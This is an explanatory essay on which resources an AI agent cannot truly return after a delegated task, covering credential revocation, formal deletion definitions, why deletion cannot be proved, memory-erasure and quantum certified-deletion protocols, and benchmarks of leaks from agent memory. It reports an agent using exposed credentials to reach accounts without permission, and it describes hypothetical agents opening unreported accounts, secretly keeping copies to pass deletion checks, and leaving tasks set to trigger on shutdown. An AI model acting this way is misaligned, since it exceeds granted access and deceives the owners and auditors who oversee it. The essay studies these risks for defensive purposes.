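# Resources an AI agent cannot hand back: learned secrets, copied files and accounts opened elsewhere

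## What can and cannot be handed back when a task ends

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands, reading files and calling other companies' services. Whoever delegates the task has to lend the agent a machine, a budget, passwords and data, and usually wants them back when the task ends. It is reasonable to ask for the machine back, but asking for a password back is close to meaningless because the agent still has it after reciting it to the owner.

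Suppose a retailer hires an agent for a week to move its customer database to a new server. The retailer lends it a virtual machine and $500 for computing costs. During the week the agent learns the database's administrator password, reads 10,000 customer records to check that they arrived intact, saves a backup before a risky step, and opens a hosting account in its own name to rehearse the move. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes how Anthropic's coding agent can already open an account with Amazon's cloud service from start to finish.

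The retailer here is the owner of the secrets, files and access. The operator is the company that runs the agent and controls its machines, stored memory and model. The verifier is whoever must be convinced at the end of the week that the agent kept nothing, and may be the retailer or an outside auditor.

### Two questions that sort the list

Resources differ in whether returning them deprives the agent of them and in whether the owner knows they exist. Almost every combination of the two occurs.

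| | Does giving it back deprive the agent of it? | Does the owner know it exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Unspent budget | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator password | No | Yes |
| Customer records | No | Yes, though perhaps not which ones the agent read |
| Backup | No | Only if the agent reported it |
| Hosting account | Yes, once the owner alone controls the login and the recovery address | Only if the agent reported it |

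Only one party at a time can have exclusive control of a machine, and the agent cannot spend a dollar it has paid back. But sending a file only copies it, so if the agent sends the backup to the retailer, the agent still has whatever it had before.

Unlike the password or the backup, the hosting account could in principle be returned in full, because control of it can pass from one party to another much as control of the machine can. But the retailer won't ask for an account it has never heard of, and its own systems may hold no trace of it (finding such accounts is a separate problem). Disclosure would solve this problem but would do nothing about the password. An unreported backup is worse than either, since the owner does not know to ask for it and would gain little from receiving it.

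### Return, relinquish, revoke, rotate

Returning something is different from relinquishing it, though people use the words loosely. An agent returns a thing when it gives it back and no longer has it, as with the machine. It relinquishes a thing when it can no longer use or recover it, even if the owner gets nothing back. The agent could relinquish the customer records by destroying every copy, without sending the retailer anything. If it sent back the backup but kept another copy, it could still use the records.

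The owner is the one who revokes and rotates credentials. To revoke a credential is to make a service refuse it. Say the retailer gave the agent a temporary access token for the old server, and on Friday evening the server stops accepting it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, argues that revocation is attractive because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent may keep running, but the other party refuses it access. Under that proposal, revocation also cancels every credential derived from the original, including any that the agent passed to agents working under it. The server will keep accepting the token, however, until it receives notice of the revocation or the token expires.

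Revocation stops the agent from reading more records but doesn't take back the 10,000 it has already read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against confusing revocation with deletion even for the agent's own identity, and proposes a separate "retired" state so that audit records survive. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that revoking only a session may leave the agent's identity registered and trusted elsewhere, as a dormant threat. It recommends off-boarding the agent as a company would an employee, by removing it from every access list and transferring or shutting down whatever it owns. That would deal with the hosting account, provided someone has a record of it.

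The retailer has to rotate the administrator password, which means setting a new one and revoking the old one. It cannot just disable the password, because its own staff use it. The agent may still remember the old password afterwards, but that password will no longer open anything. Rotation therefore removes the agent's access without making it forget, which is a large advantage because it is so hard to establish that an agent has forgotten something. There is no equivalent for the customer records, because the retailer cannot issue 10,000 people with new dates of birth.

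### Honest operators, dishonest agents, and the reverse

An agent and its operator can have different intentions. Lacsina, in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*, reported in July 2026 that an experimental OpenAI agent had used exposed credentials to get into further online accounts, beyond its intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed that the agent had taken this access without permission.

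The reverse can happen through routine logging. The migration agent deletes its working files as instructed, but the operator's logging system keeps a transcript of the whole week, including the records, and the operator tells the retailer that nothing remains. The agent had no control over the log and may have had no information that it existed.

An assurance of deletion can be false even when no one is dishonest. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to forget a sensitive fact and also removed the fact from its list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it later in the same conversation because the chat history still contained it. An agent's statement that it has deleted something is therefore weak evidence about the agent's own state and hardly any evidence about the operator's,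 so a verifier has to ask about the two separately.

### Where an agent can hold information

The first place is the context, the text the model works from during a run. If the administrator password appeared in the output of a command, it is in the context. A cache stores intermediate numbers the model computed while reading that text, which also carry information about the password. The context normally disappears when the run ends, unless the operator saves it.

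What an agent learns during a task often goes into stored memory, meaning notes, databases and files outside the model that the agent can read in later runs. This memory is designed to outlast the task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that reset after each task from agents whose later behaviour depends on what they have accumulated, which includes credentials and permissions as well as what is ordinarily called memory. Of the 435 works classified in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back its effects.

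Ohrimenko explains that conversations do not change a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up; the system stores the messages elsewhere and feeds them back as context. The customer records get into the weights only if somebody later trains on the transcripts, in which case they outlast every run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory absorbed into the original model from memory held in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it. An operator could presumably throw away an adapter trained on this one job, but probably not the original model. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, concludes that memory in weights or in cached model states is generally harder to inspect, edit and trace to a particular observation than memory kept as separate records.

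The machines the agent worked on hold files, command histories and changed settings. Anything on the borrowed virtual machine goes back to the retailer, who can wipe the disk, but anything on the operator's machines stays there. Machines may also hold unfinished work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists scheduled actions, work delegated to other agents and programs that keep running after the agent stops. It gives the example of a program set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Switching the agent off would start the task, so somebody has to disable the program first.

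The last category is outside services, such as the hosting account or a mailbox the agent sent something to. These remain after the run ends, after the machine is returned and even after the model is destroyed. Neither the owner nor the operator can control them without a login.

### An exact standard: leave no trace

Relinquishing a password can mean that it no longer works, but relinquishing information needs a different test. The cryptographers Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) supplied one in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. They asked how an honest company could know whether it had complied with a request to delete personal data.

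Their answer compares two worlds. In the real world, a person gives data to a holder, the holder does whatever it does with the data, the person asks for deletion and the holder carries the request out. In the ideal world everything else is the same, but the person never sent the data. One then looks at two things together: the contents of the holder's memory, and everything the rest of the world has seen of the holder's communications. The holder has deleted the data if no test can tell which of the two worlds these came from. Programs make random choices, so the formal version is about probabilities. For any test D that looks at the evidence and outputs 1 or 0,

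|Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

where "real" and "ideal" stand for the memory and the outside view in each world, λ is a number that sets the strength of the system's cryptography, and ε(λ) shrinks to practically nothing as λ grows. If ε is exactly zero, deletion is perfect.

This test requires more than erasing a file, because erasure can leave a gap on the disk that reveals the file's size, and that gap counts as a trace. The holder must also delete derived data, such as a summary of the retailer's customers by city. To delete everything, it must keep track of where each item went, which in the migration means keeping an inventory of every secret, copy and account. The holder also may not pass the data on. If the agent put the backup on its hosting account in a form the hosting company could read, it failed the test then, even if it later erased the backup. Garg and colleagues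 do offer a conditional version for a holder that shares data with others who also honour deletion requests.

Taken literally, the ideal world fits the migration poorly, because a retailer that sent nothing would have had no migration. Garg and colleagues sketch a better-fitting variant in which the person in the ideal world sends the same kinds of messages with different contents, so the holder may remember that it once had something but not what it was. The agent should then be compared with a twin that spent the same week moving 10,000 invented records under a different password. After deletion, nothing in the agent's memory or the operator's systems should help anyone guess which of the two did the real job.

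The definition assumes a holder that wants to comply. Garg and colleagues describe the state that deletion should leave. They set aside the task of proving deletion to somebody else, which they say is impossible in general because a malicious holder can always keep a secret copy. Experimenters can still approximate the comparison when they control both worlds. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared each agent that had seen and deleted a secret with a matched agent that had never seen it.

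### The agent that forgets the records and keeps the decision

In a harder case, the agent notices while checking the records that most of the customers live in Portugal. It therefore writes "use Lisbon hosting for this client" in its stored memory and signs a one-year contract with a hosting company there. At the end of the week, it deletes the records and the backup, and it can't name any of the customers when asked. Has it relinquished the records?

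The agent has not handed everything back by the leave-no-trace standard. A twin agent with invented customers scattered across the world would have had no reason to write the line about Lisbon or to sign the contract, which the hosting company has seen.

There is experimental evidence that information can keep affecting an agent's decisions after it has been removed. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares agents made to forget an item with a twin that never observed it. In one test, an agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. The twin avoided that provider 32% of the time. An agent whose memory record the experimenters had deleted avoided it every time, as did an agent instructed to forget. When they removed the source text but kept the agent's own notes, the figure was 80%.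 The agent never mentioned the withdrawn objection in these cases, so searching its output for the forbidden words would have found nothing. The rate fell to 32% only when the experimenters returned the agent to a point before it read the preference and reran everything after that with the preference left out. The test covered 30 scenarios and the study used small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to stronger ones. The agent paraphrases what it reads into notes and plans and then acts on those, and this mechanism probably does carry over.

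The contract is more open to argument. Yao and colleagues exclude actions already committed in the outside world from their guarantee, since rerunning the agent cannot undo a signature. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, think the leave-no-trace standard is too strict here, because it would forbid a public bulletin board, where other people read posts before their author deletes them. Under their alternative, "deletion-as-control", the holder's state after deletion may depend on the data only through effects the data has already had on others. Formally, they replay to the holder every message that outsiders actually sent, leave out the person who asked for deletion, and require that the holder's state be a plausible result of the replay. If Bob reposted Alice's post, the board may keep his copy after she deletes hers.

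Under this rule, the agent in the migration may keep the hosting company's confirmation and monthly invoices, because they came from outside. The line about Lisbon in its stored memory came from the customer records, so the agent must delete it unless it would have been about as likely to write that line without them.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, go further by trying to separate deletion from secrecy altogether. Cohen and colleagues object that the resulting standard lets a holder keep anything it has ever shown to a third party. That would be a strange rule for the retailer, since the agent would be allowed to keep the backup if it had uploaded it somewhere others could read it.

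For a delegated task, deletion-as-control seems the better account of what the agent may remember, but it is not enough for the owner. It permits the agent to disclose all 10,000 records before the deletion request arrives and still comply afterwards. So the agent or its operator also has to list the outside effects, and the retailer has to decide whether to keep or cancel the Lisbon contract. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends isolating the affected material and recording what came from what before deleting anything. If the agent wipes the records and its notes first, the retailer may find the contract on a bill some months later and have no record of why anyone signed it.

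## Why deletion of a digital copy cannot be proved

At the end of the week the retailer wants more than the agent's word that the password, the records and the backup are gone. It could ask for a signed certificate, a log of the delete commands, or answers to questions that the agent has not seen in advance. None of these can prove deletion, and a better-designed certificate would not help. The argument has three premises:

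1. Anyone who holds digital information can copy it exactly.
2. The holder can keep a copy where the verifier cannot look.
3. Any message an agent could send after deleting the information, it could also send after keeping a copy.

If the third premise holds, no message can distinguish an agent that deleted the information from one that kept it, so no message proves deletion. The third premise follows from the other two, though it may look like the doubtful one.

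### A cheat that runs the honest program

Take any honest agent and any test that a verifier might devise for it. A cheating agent can proceed as follows. When the secret arrives, it writes a second copy to some place outside the verifier's view. From then on it runs the honest agent's program without changing a line, including the part that deletes the original. Whenever the verifier asks something, it sends whatever answer the honest program produces. The second copy plays no part in any of this, so the verifier sees the same messages with the same probabilities in both cases:

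Pr[verifier accepts the cheat] = Pr[verifier accepts the honest agent]

An agent that secretly keeps a copy passes the deletion test as often as an honest agent does, so a test strict enough to fail it half the time would also fail honest agents half the time. Keeping a copy can also take almost no storage, since a 128-bit cryptographic key takes up 16 bytes.

The usual ways of strengthening a certificate don't change this. A digital signature shows who signed a statement, but a cheating agent has the same signing key as an honest one. Random questions don't help, because the cheating agent can run the honest program to answer them. Interviewing the model may not help either, because the copy is on a disk, outside the model's context. If the model can't recall the password, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, though anyone could restore the password by loading the file into a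 later run.

Cryptographers treat the impossibility of proving that ordinary data has been deleted as elementary. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain that someone who returns a locked safe without ever having had the key has given up its contents, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy. Kundu and Tan (2022), in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*, observe that a certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the holder deleted one copy. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, conclude that cryptography cannot enforce the European and Californian laws that let people request erasure of their data against a malicious company. Encrypting the data first only postpones the problem. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*,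 point out that a holder who keeps the encrypted file can read it later if the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

Proving that one still has a file is much easier than proving that one has deleted it. A storage company can do so by answering questions that nobody could answer without the file, and efficient methods exist for very large files. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, contrast those methods with their own problem, in which a device must show that it stores nothing else. After a break-in, an honest operator likewise cannot show that the intruder left without a copy, because perfect detection of stolen data is impossible for ordinary digital storage, according to *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025).

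Audits and certificates are still useful because dishonest operators are often careless. Suppose the retailer puts the chance that the operator kept a copy at 10%. If an operator that kept one would always take the precautions above, a clean audit leaves the figure at 10%. If half of such operators would leave traces that the audit finds, a clean audit lowers it to about 5%. How much a clean audit should reassure the retailer therefore depends on how careful a dishonest operator would be, which the retailer has to guess because it can't be learned from the audit.

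Proving deletion requires making one of the first two premises false. Researchers have tried both, by leaving the holder nowhere to store a copy and by using a kind of information that nobody can copy.

### Filling the device's memory

Perito and Tsudik worked with small devices such as wireless sensors, whose memory has a known and fixed size. They wanted to be sure that no malicious code remained on a device before installing new software, and they called their test a proof of secure erasure. It has four steps:

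1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and sends them.
2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device reads the bits back to the verifier, which compares them with the originals.
4. If they match, the verifier sends the new software.

The device needs a little read-only memory for the routines that receive and send the bits. Everything else gets overwritten.

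Suppose a device with M bits of memory secretly keeps k bits of something else. It has M − k bits left in which to record the random string, and these can be in 2^(M−k) different states. Each state leads the device to return one particular string, so it can answer correctly for at most 2^(M−k) of the 2^M strings that the verifier might have sent:

Pr[cheat passes] ≤ 2^(M−k) / 2^M = 2^(−k)

If a device with three bits of memory holds one back, the other two have only four states for eight possible strings, so the device passes at most half the time. A device that holds back a 128-bit key passes with probability at most 2^(−128), or about 3 in 10^39. Compression doesn't help, because random strings have no shorter description.

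The k in this formula is the number of incompressible bits, and some secrets have very few. Whether most of the retailer's customers live in Portugal takes only one bit to store, so a device could keep that fact and still pass the test half the time. The verifier would have to repeat the test with fresh strings, and 20 repetitions would reduce the device's chance of passing every time to about one in a million.

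This guarantee holds however much computing power the cheat has, provided that nobody has altered the hardware and the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. If the device can send 16 bytes to any other machine, the key is certain to survive. Perito and Tsudik needed to isolate the device only during the test, because they just wanted the device itself to be clean. For a secret, isolation has to start when the device receives it, because even a perfect erasure doesn't remove copies the device has already sent elsewhere.

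Sending the whole memory back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter reply. A plain hash, a short fingerprint of the data, does not work because the device could compute it as the bits arrived and never store them. They instead used a fingerprint that depends on a key, and made the last part of the random string the key, so the device cannot begin until it has received everything. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, receiving the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest fingerprint took 28 seconds.

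They also suggested checking only a random sample of memory blocks, which works better for detecting malware than for detecting secrets. In their example, a sensor's memory has 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512 of them. Malicious code that fills 51 blocks goes undetected less than 1% of the time, but a 128-bit key fits in a single block and would go undetected 90% of the time.

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011), in *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, avoid sending so much random data by designing functions that have a short description but take a large amount of memory to compute. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the device computes values from it, each a hash of earlier ones, until its memory is full. The verifier then asks for some of the values and expects them quickly. A device that has deleted values to make room for a secret has to recompute them, which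 requires earlier values it no longer has. The proof treats the computation as a game played on a network of points, where a pebble on a point marks a value currently in memory. It also assumes an idealised hash function, so the guarantee is no longer unconditional. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, add that the computing time grows with the square of the memory size.

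### When the device can call for help

Isolation is hard to enforce. Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming other devices' radio signals, but Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get round jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. The paper also proves, in an abstract model of communication, that erasure protocols need some limit on outsiders. No protocol withstands a helper at zero distance from the verifier, but for every greater distance there is a protocol that does.

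*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into protocols with numerical guarantees. The protocols allow the device to communicate with a distant helper that has unlimited memory. In the simplest of the three, the verifier fills the device with random data, then repeatedly asks for a randomly chosen block and times each reply. The helper can help the device between rounds, but it is too far away to receive a question and send back the answer in time. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply within one microsecond cannot have come from a helper more than 150 metres away.

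If the memory has m blocks, the verifier asks r questions and the device has kept y bits for itself, the device passes with probability at most

(1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(−y)

The second term is the same as in Perito and Tsudik's test. The first is the chance that every question misses the one block the device cannot produce, and it shrinks slowly as the verifier asks more questions. If 8 KB of memory is divided into 256 blocks of 32 bytes, a device that gives up one block to hide a 128-bit key would pass 71 questions about 76% of the time. The verifier would need roughly 1,765 questions to reduce that to one in a thousand.

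Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 questions when they tried out seven erasure protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. They chose that number because it guarantees, with 99.9% probability, that the device has erased 90% of the memory under test. This may be good enough for removing malware, but the remaining 10% of 8 KB has room for about 50 keys. Their timings for the protocols described above, with the fastest hash function in each case, were:

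| Protocol | Share erased | Withstands a distant helper? | 2 KB on the two slower devices | 8 KB on the fastest device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All | No | 2.4 and 2.9 seconds | 23.2 seconds |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | All | No | 3.2 and 10.0 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 seconds on both | 29.7 seconds |

No protocol was best on every device. The quickest run took 1.3 seconds for 8 KB, but it used a protocol that guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The slowest combination of protocol and hash function needed almost four minutes for 2 KB. The protocols ran at tolerable speed on cheap hardware, but the experimenters erased only a small fixed part of each device's 138 to 440 KB of memory, because going further risked overwriting memory that the running program needed.

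Timed questions have a more basic problem for an owner trying to protect a secret. A prompt reply shows that the nearby device answered from its own memory, but not what the distant helper has. The device could have sent the helper the key before the test began. Bursuc and colleagues were trying to remove malware from a device, so a copy elsewhere did not matter for their purpose.

### The same test on a server cluster

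The migration agent runs on the operator's servers and is connected to the internet all week. To apply the erasure test there, the verifier would first need a complete list of everything that can store data, including main memory, the memory on AI chips, disks, backups and the small memories inside network cards, because a key would fit in any of them. The operator would then have to stop all other work on those machines and let the verifier overwrite the storage, including the model's weights. The operator would have to reload the weights from a source that had never been in contact with the secret, because otherwise the backup of the weights could contain a copy of the secret.

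Filling a server that has 1 TB of memory and 30 TB of disk over a 100-gigabit line would take about 40 minutes, so the amount of data is not the main obstacle. Detecting a helper by timing the server's responses is harder, because the helper could be the next server in the rack. Light travels a metre and back in about seven nanoseconds, a delay that would be lost in the ordinary variation of the server's response time. The verifier would have to cut the server's cables to rule out a helper.

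The agent's outside connections would also have to be cut before it learned the password, but it learned the password in order to log in to a server elsewhere. An agent whose job is to call other companies' services breaks the isolation assumption by doing that job.

Researchers studying how countries could inspect one another's AI data centres have considered how to control what leaves a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every wire that carries information in or out. The taps would hash all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the underlying data and have a secure facility check it. A gateway would also remove hidden signals, such as messages in packet timing or headers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers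 for a few months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers accounting for the use of AI chips, discusses tamper-evident packaging, cameras, inspections for hidden power cables and private meetings with employees who might report violations.

Governments might accept all this under a treaty, but a retailer with a $500 computing budget is unlikely to get it. Even if it did, the auditor would have to recognise a 16-byte key, possibly disguised, in a week of legitimate traffic.

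### Information that nobody can copy

The first premise is true of bits but not of quantum states. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can encode a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubit in the basis used to encode it gives the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the original. The holder also can't make a spare copy first, because the no-cloning theorem rules out any general method for copying an unknown quantum state.

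Broadbent and Islam used these facts to design encryption with certified deletion, in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that they have given up the chance to read it. Bartusek and Khurana have a simpler version. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a single bit, 1. She prepares six qubits holding random bits. Three are message positions, in the computational basis, and three are check positions, in the Hadamard basis.

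| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | message | check | message | message | check | check |
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's result in the Hadamard basis | random | 0 | random | random | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's result in the computational basis | 1 | random | 0 | 1 | random | random |

Alice adds up the bits in the message positions. The total is even, so she leaves her message as it is. If it had been odd, she would have flipped the message. She sends Bob the six qubits and keeps the result and the list of which positions are which as the key.

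If Alice later gives Bob the key, he measures positions 1, 3 and 4 in the computational basis, finds an even total and knows that the message is 1. If she asks him to delete the message instead, he measures all six qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends her the results as a certificate. Alice checks only positions 2, 5 and 6, and accepts if they read 0, 1, 1. The measurement that produced the certificate also replaced the contents of the message positions with noise, so the key is no longer useful to Bob.

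Suppose Bob tries to read the message and still pass the deletion check by measuring every qubit in the computational basis. He gets the three message bits, but his results in the three check positions are random, and they match Alice's with probability 1/8. In general, a cheat who reads k check positions in the wrong basis passes with probability 2^(−k). He can't avoid the check positions, because he doesn't know where they are until he has the key. Reading only one or two qubits would lower his risk, but he needs every message position to tell odd from even.

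Bob has subtler options, such as measuring halfway between the two bases. Broadbent and Islam's proof covers all of them, however much computing power he has. It relies on a form of the uncertainty principle which, leaving out a small allowance for error, reads

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

Here n is the number of qubits, X is the result Alice would get by measuring them in the computational basis, and Z is the result she would get in the Hadamard basis. The first term measures how hard X is to guess for someone holding the quantum system E. The second measures how much extra information it would take to turn Bob's results Z′ into Z. If Bob's certificate is nearly correct, the second term is small, so the first must be large, and he has little chance of guessing the bits that hide the message.

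Broadbent and Islam define security using the probability that Alice accepts the certificate and that Bob, now holding the key, also outputs 1 as his guess about what she encrypted. This probability must be essentially the same whether she encrypted the real message or a string of zeros. They do not require that Bob know nothing whenever Alice accepts, because the cheat in the example gets past her one time in eight and knows the message when he does.

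Later work has removed several restrictions. Kundu and Tan designed a version for people who do not trust their own quantum devices, though it requires extra rounds of communication. Bartusek and Khurana extended certified deletion to public-key encryption and several other kinds, and showed that after a valid certificate no one can recover the message, even with unlimited computing power. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) describes a form in which anyone, not just the sender, can check the certificate using a public key.

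Until recently, the schemes that met the strictest definition under standard assumptions needed more qubits per message bit as the desired level of security rose. If each of the retailer's 10,000 records takes up 1,000 bytes, the records total 80 million bits and would need about 10 billion qubits at 128 qubits per bit. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reduced the requirement for long messages to little more than one qubit per bit.

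*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, September 2026) removed the customer's need for quantum equipment. The customer's ordinary computer sends the server a function that has two inputs for each output, built so that the server cannot find both. The server prepares a quantum state that combines the two inputs for one output, and the protocol hides the customer's bit in the phase, which is the relation between those inputs in the state. To delete the bit, the server measures the state, which yields one of the two inputs and destroys the phase that held the bit. Anyone can check that input by running the function.

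The customer can also check, without damaging the stored data, that nobody has taken a usable copy, and can retrieve the data while making the server lose it. This comes close to returning information the way one returns a machine. However, the server needs a quantum computer. The guarantee also holds only against an adversary with limited computing power, because the ordinary messages exchanged during the upload remain and in principle determine the quantum state.

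### The key has to come after the certificate

A more serious limitation for an AI agent than the shortage of quantum computers is that Bob must produce his certificate before he gets the key. Broadbent and Islam explain that otherwise he could extract the message without disturbing the ciphertext, then still produce a convincing certificate. Kalai and Raizes likewise define security by a game in which the adversary receives the decryption key only after its certificate has passed.

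The migration agent cannot work under that condition, because its task requires it to use the password and read the records. Once it has read them, it holds ordinary bits that it can copy freely, so the cheat from the beginning of the argument works again. A quantum certificate would then prove only that the agent had destroyed the encrypted version of data it also had in plain text.

Certified deletion would suit the backup better. If the retailer encrypted the backup and kept the key, the agent could store the encrypted copy for the week and then prove that it had deleted it. Ordinary encryption already provides most of this protection, since a copy is unreadable without the key. Quantum encryption with certified deletion would also protect the retailer if the key leaked after the deletion.

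Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout, so an agent could in principle work on the records without reading them. Bartusek and Khurana show how a server could process a client's data this way and then certify its deletion. Their guarantee holds only if the server follows the rules during the calculation, though it may turn malicious afterwards. The agent's model would also have to run on encrypted quantum data, which is far beyond present hardware. This method would not protect the password, because the agent needs the actual password to log in.

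### What a proof has to limit

One way to examine any product or protocol that is supposed to prove deletion is to look for the step at which the cheating agent would fail. The cheat fails in the sensor test because the device has no spare memory and no connection to the outside, and in certified deletion because nobody can copy the qubits. Trusted hardware that restricts which programs a machine can run could also stop it. If the cheat would succeed at every step, the certificate is only a promise, and its value depends on who made it.

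Deletion can be proved only if the agent's storage, communication or ability to copy is limited from the moment it first has access to the secret. If an agent has already read a password while connected to the internet, it is too late to impose such a limit.

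## Information kept in an agent's notes and stored memory

The cheating agent in the deletion argument relied on a hidden copy, but deletion can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. The operator may want to comply with the retailer's request, control every disk and database its agent uses, and let an auditor search them. Some of the information can still remain, because an agent rewrites what it reads and the rewritten versions end up in places where nobody thinks to look.

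### One access code, six copies

On Monday morning the retailer tells the migration agent that the console of the old server opens with the access code 61947. By Wednesday the operator's systems hold the following:

| Copy | Contents | After the operator erases only the message |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's message | "The console code is 61947" | Gone from the live database, perhaps still in freed disk space and in a backup |
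| Embedding of the message | A list of numbers representing its meaning, used for searching | Often only marked as deleted |
| Monday's summary, written by the agent | "Reached the console with 61947, disk 80% full" | Remains |
| Embedding of the summary | Another list of numbers | Remains |
| Tuesday's plan, written from the summary | "Log in with 61947 at 2 a.m." | Remains |
| Wednesday's file, shared with a second agent | "Codes are site number, then rack number. This is site 619, rack 47" | Remains, and a search for 61947 misses it |

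Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested how often secrets from a conversation end up in the notes derived from it. They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write summaries and lists of facts from them. The model copied the exact secret into its notes in 60 cases. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, an attacker with all the files could recover 70 of the 71 secrets, though this count includes secrets for which a surviving note revealed only the topic. In a smaller run with 35 secrets, all 35 deleted messages were still in freed pages of the database file, and embeddings marked as deleted were enough to identify 26 of them.

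Letting old messages expire doesn't always remove the information in them either. Ohrimenko gave a model only the last five messages of a conversation. The user's message saying they lived in Paris was no longer included, but a reply based on it was, so the model's next answer also used that information.

### Asking the agent to forget

The retailer's easiest option is to tell the agent to forget the code. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested such requests with BEMULA, a set of 50 simulated conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. A request may cover a single fact, a category such as medical information, a period of time, or a conclusion that the user never stated but that follows from other facts. To pass, a memory system must have stored the information before the request. Afterwards, it must withhold the information when asked directly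 or with any of five kinds of trick question, keep unrelated facts, and still be able to learn a new fact of the same kind.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, and also tried giving a model the whole conversation. No combination passed more than 2 of the 135 requests. One wrong answer fails a request, so this figure understates the systems' performance, but the separate scores were also poor, with a best of 36% on the trick questions.

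Many of the failures occurred because the request to remove a fact never changed what was in the store. A basic retrieval system has no delete function, so it stored the request alongside the fact. Another system compressed each stretch of conversation once and never edited the result. LangMem can delete facts, but it sometimes deleted too much. With one model, it scored only 20% on questions about unrelated facts and had lost the user's street address, which nobody had asked it to delete. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, a model answered more questions about certain facts correctly after the user asked it to remove them (95%) than before (89%), possibly because the request repeated the facts closer to the questions.

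An operator can delete records directly instead of through the conversation, but it needs to know what its software does when it deletes them. Ameur and colleagues used the delete function of mem0, a widely available memory system, after a run of 60 messages. The function removed 20 memories, but six secrets were still on disk because mem0 writes the text of each deleted memory to a history database. An honest operator who had never read mem0's code would have told the retailer that those secrets were gone.

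### Testing what remains after deletion

AfterDeleteBench, an October 2026 benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, tests the case where the operator deletes the right record but overlooks a summary of it. In each trial, one agent receives a message containing an invented secret, the memory system writes a summary, and the experimenters delete the message. The matched control uses a neutral message instead. The model sees only what remains in memory after the deletion.

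A single question of the form "What is my ...?" recovered the secret in 136 of 200 trials with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and in 128 of another 200 with unfamiliar types of secret and wording. The control agents never produced the secret. When the memory held only individual records and no summary, deletion worked and the question recovered nothing.

The summary in this test was the original records joined together word for word, so the model could unsurprisingly read the secret there. The result mainly shows that a receipt for a deleted record can be truthful even though the agent still has the record's contents. The 68% in the first set understates the problem, because 50 of the 200 profiles split the secret across several records and the model never put any of those together. It recovered the secret in 136 of the other 150, or 91%.

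A further test used secrets made up of a region, a code word and a number. The memory held the three parts separately, together with a public rule for joining them, much like the retailer's site and rack numbers. The full secret did not appear in any of the 1,248 memory states, so an auditor searching for it would have found nothing. A single question still recovered it in 62% to 99% of trials, depending on the model and the set of secrets. When the experimenters left out the number, no model produced the whole secret, but most replies still gave the region and the code word. A partial leak can be almost as bad as a full one, because someone who learns that the console code starts with 619, for example, has only 100 codes left to try.

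### Telling remembering from guessing

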